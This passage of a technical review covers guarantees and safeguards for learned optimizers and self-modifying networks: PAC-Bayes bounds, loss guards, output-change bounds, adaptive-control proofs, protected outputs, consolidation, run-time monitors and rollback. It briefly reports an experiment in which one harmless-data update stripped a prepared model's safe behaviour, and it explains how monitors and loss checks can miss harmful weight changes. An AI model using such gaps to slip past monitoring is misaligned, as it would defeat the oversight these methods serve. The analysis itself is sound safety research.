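| GLISTA | 50 | −41.0 dB | −39 dB |

Sambharya and Stellato attribute LISTA's poor result to its many parameters, which make D large and the bound hard to minimise. But TiLISTA also has many parameters, and its guarantee is close to its test results. The choice of prior probably explains part of the difference. TiLISTA's prior was centred on a precomputed matrix that works well unchanged in ALISTA, while LISTA's was centred on ISTA, which makes hardly any progress in ten steps. Meta-training therefore had to move LISTA further from its prior.

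Statistical guarantees can be much tighter than worst-case ones. For a hand-designed method that sharpens blurred images, Sambharya and Stellato estimated that worst-case analysis guarantees a certain accuracy after 80,932 steps. Using a sample of 1,000 images, they could guarantee that 90% of images reach that accuracy within 362 steps, and in tests 285 steps were enough for 90%. But the correction term never disappears, and in another experiment, with learned starting weights for a small network, no choice of settings could guarantee a failure rate below 5%.

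### Guaranteeing convergence from a finite test

These bounds cover a fixed number of steps, whereas convergence concerns what happens as the number of steps goes to infinity, which nobody can observe. Sucker and Ochs (2024), in *A Generalization Result for Convergence in Learning-to-Optimize*, test for conditions that imply convergence instead. For some positive constants a and b, every step must satisfy

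ℓ(w(t+1)) + a · ‖w(t+1) − w(t)‖² ≤ ℓ(w(t))

‖∇ℓ(w(t+1))‖ ≤ b · ‖w(t+1) − w(t)‖

The first condition requires the loss to fall more when the step is larger. The second rules out tiny steps where the gradient is still large, so the optimizer can't stall there. If the weights also stay bounded, a known theorem shows that they converge to a critical point, where the gradient is zero, for a broad class of losses that includes many nonconvex ones. Sucker and Ochs count how often the conditions hold on the training tasks and use a PAC-Bayes bound to extend the result to new tasks.

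On quadratic problems with 200 variables, the bound guaranteed convergence for about 75% of tasks, and noticeably more converged in tests. The second experiment trained a neural network with 351 weights to fit a curve to 50 noisy points. The guarantee covered about 92% of these tasks, and the learned optimizer reduced the loss faster than a tuned Adam. Neither learned optimizer needed a trusted term or a guard.

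The word "guarantee" is too strong for what the experiments checked, as Sucker and Ochs largely acknowledge. They tested the conditions for 500 steps on the quadratic problems, and an optimizer could violate them afterwards, so the result is closer to a guarantee of good behaviour for 500 steps than to one of convergence. Over a finite number of steps, some value of b nearly always satisfies the second condition, so they had to check only the first there. The first condition also requires the loss to fall at every step, which makes the method unsuitable for ordinary neural-network training with random batches of data.

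Later work has extended the guarantees to more kinds of solver. *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026) gives a PAC-Bayes bound for a solver that uses a different pair of networks at each step, again for a fixed number of steps. *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* (2025) needs no random sampling because it computes a worst-case guarantee for learned settings over a whole set of convex problems.

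The need for random sampling seriously limits what these guarantees offer anyone who trains large models. A statistical guarantee from small meta-training tasks doesn't extend to a model with 8 billion parameters, a size at which VeLO was unstable, because that model isn't a random draw from those tasks. Even a valid guarantee of a 5% failure rate may not reassure a company about to start one very expensive run.

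### What the loss leaves out

All of these guarantees concern a quantity that someone chose to measure, usually the loss. Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, both starting at 0, and the loss is ½(w₁ − 1)². The second weight affects how the network behaves in a situation absent from the training data. With a learning rate of 0.2, gradient descent moves w₁ to 0.2 and leaves w₂ alone, which gives a loss of 0.32. A learned optimizer proposes 0.9 for w₁ and 50 for w₂, which gives a loss of 0.005. The loss guard accepts the learned proposal because its loss is lower, and the change in w₂ doesn't affect the loss.

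Falling back on gradient descent doesn't solve this problem when the unmeasured behaviour depends on the same weights as the loss. In the *Hair-Trigger Alignment* experiment, a single ordinary gradient update on harmless data removed a specially prepared model's safe behaviour. A guard that checks only the loss would have accepted that update if it lowered the loss on the harmless data, and the trusted optimizer could have made the same update.

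Statistical bounds are more flexible, because Sambharya and Stellato's method works for any quantity that a program can evaluate, even one the optimizer wasn't trained on. A developer could fine-tune a model on many randomly chosen datasets, count how often it stops refusing a fixed list of harmful requests, and bound that rate for new datasets from the same source. The bound would apply only to the requests on the list and to runs of the length tested.

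## Can behaviour itself be kept within trained bounds?

A limit on how far the weights move also limits how far the outputs move. For a single linear layer, the link takes one line. If the weights change from W to W + Δ, the output for an input x changes by Δ·x, and

‖Δ·x‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖ · ‖x‖

‖x‖ is the length of the input, and ‖Δ‖, the norm of the change, is the largest factor by which Δ can stretch a vector. If the change has a norm of 0.1 and the input has a length of 5, the output can't move by more than 0.5. This holds for every input of that length, including inputs nobody has tested, whichever update rule produced the change.

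### The bound in deeper networks

Each further layer can amplify the changes made before it. Suppose a network has L layers, each with a norm of at most M, and activation functions such as ReLU or tanh, which don't amplify anything. If every layer changes by at most δ, the output changes by at most

((M + δ)^L − M^L) · ‖x‖

The table uses M = 2, δ = 0.1 and an input of length 5.

| Layers | Largest possible change in the output |
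|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 3,220 |

The bound grows partly because deeper networks can produce larger outputs. But it also rises as a share of the largest possible output, from 5% with one layer to 63% with ten. Keeping every layer's norm at or below 1 would reduce the ten-layer figure to about 8.

Holding the ten-layer network in the table to a change of 0.5 would require limiting the change in each layer to about 0.00002, which leaves the network little room to learn. Even in a single layer, a limit that protects existing behaviour also restricts learning. After an injury, a robot may need to change a motor command from 0.3 to −0.7 for an input of length 5. This requires a δ of at least 0.2, which would also let the output for any other input of that length change by 1.

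The bound compares outputs for the same input, so it doesn't cover how a robot's movements change its later inputs. The contraction proofs have the same limitation.

### Different weights, same function

Weights can also move a long way without changing the outputs at all. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed this in two-layer linear networks, whose output is W₂·W₁·x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing

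W₁ with Q·W₁, and W₂ with W₂·Q⁻¹

leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹ cancels Q. With one weight per layer, the pairs (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) both multiply the input by 1, although they are 99 apart. The pair (1, −1) is only 2 away from (1, 1), but it reverses every output. A monitor that raised an alarm at a distance of 10 would therefore react to the harmless change and miss the harmful one.

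Braun and colleagues let a network's weights drift at random among solutions to the same task. The activity of the hidden neurons changed so much that a decoder fitted to the original activity soon failed, while the network's outputs stayed the same. They also took a ReLU network that recognised handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing its answer for any training image.

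They conclude that the trade-off between keeping old knowledge and learning new things need not apply to a whole network, even if it applies to single connections. But two networks that give the same outputs on the training data may give different outputs on other inputs. Some weights affect the output only for input patterns that never occur in training, so they can take any value without changing the training error.

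The same update can also affect networks that compute the same function differently. Raising the second weight by 0.1 raises the output for an input of 1 by 0.1 if the weights are (1, 1), but by 10 if they are (100, 0.01). Braun and colleagues proved that, in their linear networks, the solutions most robust to random weight changes are those that keep hidden activity and output weights small. Drift that leaves the outputs unchanged can therefore make later updates more disruptive.

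### Adaptive control: a bound with a proof

Engineers have proved limits on behaviour for one kind of system that changes its own weights. In adaptive control, a controller adjusts some of its coefficients during operation to cope with forces its designers could not predict. *Control-oriented meta-learning* (Richards, Azizan and colleagues, 2022) combines this with a neural network. The outer loop learns the hidden layers, which turn a vehicle's position and velocity into features. During operation, these layers stay fixed, and the controller adjusts only the last layer, which combines the features into an estimate of the outside force.

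A scalar version shows how the proof works. Let s be a drone's speed error, u the controller's push, z a feature and a the unknown strength of the wind:

rate of change of s = u + a·z

The controller doesn't know a, so it uses an estimate â. It pushes against the error and against the estimated wind, and it updates the estimate as it flies:

u = −k·s − â·z

rate of change of â = γ·s·z

The update multiplies an error by a feature's activity, much as the delta rule does. To show that the system is stable, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like stored energy and never increases. Here it is

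V = ½·s² + (â − a)² / (2γ)

Its rate of change is

s·(−k·s − (â − a)·z) + (â − a)·s·z = −k·s²

The terms containing the unknown wind cancel, so V can't rise. Suppose a = 2, z = k = γ = 1, and both the error and the estimate start at zero. V starts at 2, so the error can't exceed 2 in size. The error actually peaks at 1.09 after 1.2 seconds and is about 0.01 after 10 seconds. Without adaptation, it would settle at 2.

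This bound holds for a flight of any length, regardless of the training horizon, and for any positive k and γ, so the outer loop can tune k and γ without endangering stability. It also concerns behaviour more directly than a limit on weights does, because the full proof shows that the vehicle converges to its target path whether or not the estimated coefficients converge to the true ones.

The proof holds only if some fixed combination of the features reproduces the true outside force exactly and the designers already know the rest of the vehicle's dynamics. If the wind adds a force d that the features can't represent, the rate of change of V becomes −k·s² + s·d. V can then rise when the error is small, and the estimate may drift.

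Richards and colleagues trained the features to minimise tracking error in simulated flights, instead of fitting them to recorded forces. They trained on winds of up to 6 metres per second and tested in winds of up to 9. Over 200 test flights of a simulated rotorcraft, their features gave the lowest tracking errors, and the advantage over fitted features was clearest when there were few training flights. They showed that with a constant feature, their controller reduces to a standard controller that corrects for accumulated error, so the learned features matter most when the force depends on how the vehicle is moving.

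### Neural-Fly on a real drone

In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) tested a similar design on a real drone. They trained the features on 12 minutes of flight in six steady winds of up to 6.1 metres per second. During training, a second network learned to predict the wind from the features, and the outer loop penalised features that helped it do so. This pushed information about the particular wind into the coefficients that adapt in flight. The table shows the average distance from the target path, in centimetres.

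| Wind (m/s) | Conventional controller | Adaptation without learned features | Features learned on another drone | Features learned on the same drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 | 21.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

The last two winds were stronger than any in training. Neural-Fly still had the lowest error, but at 12.1 metres per second its error was three times as large as in still air. Each test lasted only about 44 seconds.

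The theorem behind Neural-Fly allows for imperfect features, so it promises a limited error and not zero error. The distance from the target path shrinks exponentially until it is no more than the largest value of

C₁·d + C₂·ε + C₃·(λ·‖a‖ + rate of change of a)

where d is the part of the force that the features can't represent, ε is measurement noise, and a now stands for the best coefficients for the current wind. The decay rate λ keeps the estimates from drifting but adds to the error. The training procedure also limits how strongly the network's layers can amplify their inputs, which helps keep the constants under control. But nobody knows d for a wind the drone has never met. The theorem therefore gives the form of the bound, and an engineer who wants a number for a new wind has to assume a value for d.

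O'Connell and colleagues chose not to adapt the whole network because this would be too slow for flight control and could produce unpredictable outputs. The controller in *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) has an even narrower scope, adapting to a single hidden quantity within one physical task. The paper attributes to this restriction stability guarantees that general meta-reinforcement learning can't offer. Adaptation in flight also helps with changes other than wind. In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026), a real quadrotor with 35% extra payload followed its path better when its model adapted than without adaptation.

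These proofs are possible partly because the designer specifies where the vehicle should be at every moment, so a small tracking error means both a good score and the intended behaviour. Najarro and Risi scored their walking robot only on distance, so a similar proof would have no target movement to use.

### Updates that must preserve earlier outputs

When nobody can specify the whole behaviour, a designer can still protect examples of it. Javidnia (2026), in *Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning*, builds this protection into each update. The program stores some inputs along with the network's outputs for them, and then works as follows:

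1. It computes an ordinary gradient step and removes the part that would most change the protected outputs.
2. It shortens what remains until the protected outputs change by no more than a set tolerance.
3. It adds a local correction to the network's output. This restores the protected outputs exactly and gives the current training examples the outputs that the unrestricted step would have given them.
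4. If the requirements conflict or a check fails, it rejects the whole update and returns to the previous state.

Javidnia defines functional compatibility, κ, as the share of the squared gradient that survives the first step. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4) and the protected output depends only on the first weight, the program keeps (0, 4), so κ is 16/25, or 0.64. If the loss is smooth enough and the program takes the whole remaining step, the improvement stored in the weights is at least κ/3 of what the unrestricted step would have achieved, or about 21% here.

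The exact guarantee covers only the stored inputs. The local correction is zero outside small regions around particular inputs, so it works like a list of exceptions. If a harmful request were stored for a language model, the method would preserve the model's output for that request but would not guarantee a refusal if someone reworded it. Javidnia says that protecting unseen inputs requires further assumptions. He also proves that no finite record can certify future performance without such assumptions, because two data streams may be identical until today and then require opposite answers.

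Javidnia tested his method on three small networks, two for images and one for text. At 750 points in ordinary training, he checked whether any protected output had moved by more than 0.005. His method passed every time. Removing the conflicting part of the gradient passed in 12%, 35% and 0% of cases in the three networks, and replaying old examples never passed. This comparison is weak evidence about which method is best, because only his method keeps shortening its step until it meets the tolerance. The protection also slowed learning. The median improvement stored in the weights was 35% and 28% of the unrestricted improvement in the image networks and 12% in the text network.

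In more controlled tests, the stored improvement rose almost in proportion to κ. But even the largest updates in these tests were about 12,000 times smaller than ordinary ones in one image network, 1,100 times smaller in the other and 13 times smaller in the text network. In the image networks, Javidnia could not construct the comparison at any of the points he tried with updates a tenth of the ordinary size or larger.

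The practical gains were also modest. On two of three collections of images that change over time, the strongest classical competitor used no protection. Javidnia's method beat it on a combined score for remembering and learning, by 0.248 to 0.239 on one collection and 0.381 to 0.374 on the other.

Even so, checking earlier outputs can catch harm that checking the loss misses. The loss guard let a learned optimizer move an unmeasured weight from 0 to 50. If a protected input had depended on that weight, Javidnia's method would have blocked the change or corrected the output for that input.

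### Slowing change in important weights

Consolidation methods protect weights instead of examples, by estimating how much each weight matters for what the network has already learned and making the important ones harder to change. They are inspired by metaplasticity, the way a synapse's history affects how easily it changes later.

Aguilar, Zainal and Kavehei (2026), in *Metaplasticity as adaptive gradient preconditioning for incremental learning*, describe three established methods that all pull important weights back towards their old values. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) measures importance by how strongly the network's predicted probabilities depend on a weight. Synaptic intelligence adds up each weight's contribution during training. Memory-aware synapses measure how strongly the outputs respond to each weight, which requires no labels.

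Their own method, SynGAP, has no such pull. It multiplies each weight's gradient by

1 − tanh(c·(F + λ)) + ε

where F is a running average of the weight's importance, λ is a small constant for numerical stability, and ε keeps every weight slightly plastic. The program sets c from the average importance across the network. If it makes a weight of average importance learn at half speed, a weight four times as important learns at about 2.4% of full speed, ignoring the two small constants.

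Aguilar and colleagues tested SynGAP on two sets of images whose classes arrive in sequence. Forgetting is the average drop, in percentage points, from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-100: final accuracy | CIFAR-100: forgetting | CORe50: final accuracy | CORe50: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 6.6% | 51.6 | 59.0% | 41.6 |
| Online version of EWC | 6.8% | 64.4 | 40.5% | 60.5 |
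| Replay of stored examples | 17.6% | 48.6 | 67.2% | 33.7 |
| SynGAP | 27.3% | 37.9 | 68.7% | 30.9 |
| Training on everything at once | 67.8% | – | 99.6% | – |

SynGAP forgot least, but it still lost 38 and 31 points, which is far from keeping behaviour within its old range. It also stores a small number of past examples, so slower learning in important weights may not explain all of its advantage. EWC forgot more than plain gradient descent on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, this is partly because plain gradient descent learned less and so had less to forget.

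Slowing a weight's updates, like clipping them, limits how fast the weight changes but not how far it can eventually move. At 2.4% of full speed, 1,000 updates in the same direction move a weight as far as 24 full-speed updates. EWC does resist movement away from a weight's earlier value, but neither EWC nor slowing checks the network's outputs. SynGAP's measure of importance doesn't depend on whether the network's answers were right, so it can protect bad behaviour as strongly as good behaviour.

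### Monitors and saved weights

Operators can also let the network change, then step in when something goes wrong. The simplest intervention is to freeze the weights, but this doesn't work for robots like the simulated runner that needed its changing weights to move. Another is rollback, which restores weights saved earlier. A run-time monitor determines when to intervene by comparing a measurement taken during use with a limit.

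In a single linear layer, a monitor and rollback can enforce the bound on outputs. Suppose inputs never exceed a length of 5, each update has a norm of at most 0.001, and outputs must stay within 0.5 of those from the saved weights. Keeping the weights within 0.1 of the saved ones guarantees this. If the monitor checks every 50 updates and restores the saved weights whenever the distance exceeds 0.05, the weights can't move more than 0.1 from the saved ones between checks. In a deep network, the same calculation would require impractically small limits, so it makes more sense to monitor the outputs.

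One way to check for changes in behaviour is to run a fixed set of test inputs at intervals and compare the answers with saved ones. If the network's behaviour has changed on 1% of the inputs it receives, a random sample of 300 of them will miss the change about 5% of the time. The sample has to come from the conditions in which the network is used, and detecting a rare but dangerous change requires a much larger sample.

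Testing a plastic network in this way is harder than testing a fixed one, because the test inputs themselves can change its weights. The monitor should therefore test a copy. If the network's behaviour depends on continuing weight changes, the copy must keep its plasticity switched on and receive whole sequences of inputs. If the network controls a robot, the copy would also need a simulated body, because recorded sensor readings don't respond to what the copy does.

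Rollback has to restore any eligibility traces or running averages along with the weights, because otherwise the network would combine old weights with new traces. Javidnia's program restores the complete state after a rejected update. Rollback also leaves the rule unchanged, so the same failure can recur. If a rule raises a weight by 0.001 per step and the robot falls once the weight passes 1, restoring a weight of 0 only delays the next fall by another 1,000 steps. It doesn't undo the first fall, and it erases whatever the robot learned after the restored state was saved.

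These measures differ in how much of the desired behaviour someone must specify beforehand:

| Measure | What someone must specify |
|---|---|
| Adaptive control | The full target path and most of the vehicle's dynamics |
| Protected outputs | Example inputs with acceptable outputs |
| Output monitor | Test inputs or measurements, and how much change to allow |
| Limit on weight change | Acceptable starting weights and a maximum distance, but no target behaviour |
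| Consolidation | No target behaviour, only past data and a measure of importance |
| Freezing | No target behaviour, but someone must judge the frozen network acceptable |
| Rollback | An acceptable saved state and a condition for returning to it |

A monitor for a walking robot could rely on recordings from meta-training instead of a written specification, and raise an alarm when the robot's joint angles or speeds leave the recorded range. But a robot that loses the use of a leg may have to limp, and if no robot limped in training, the alarm will sound even though the plasticity is working as intended. The designers would have to decide in advance which new movements to allow, or have a person judge them when they appear.
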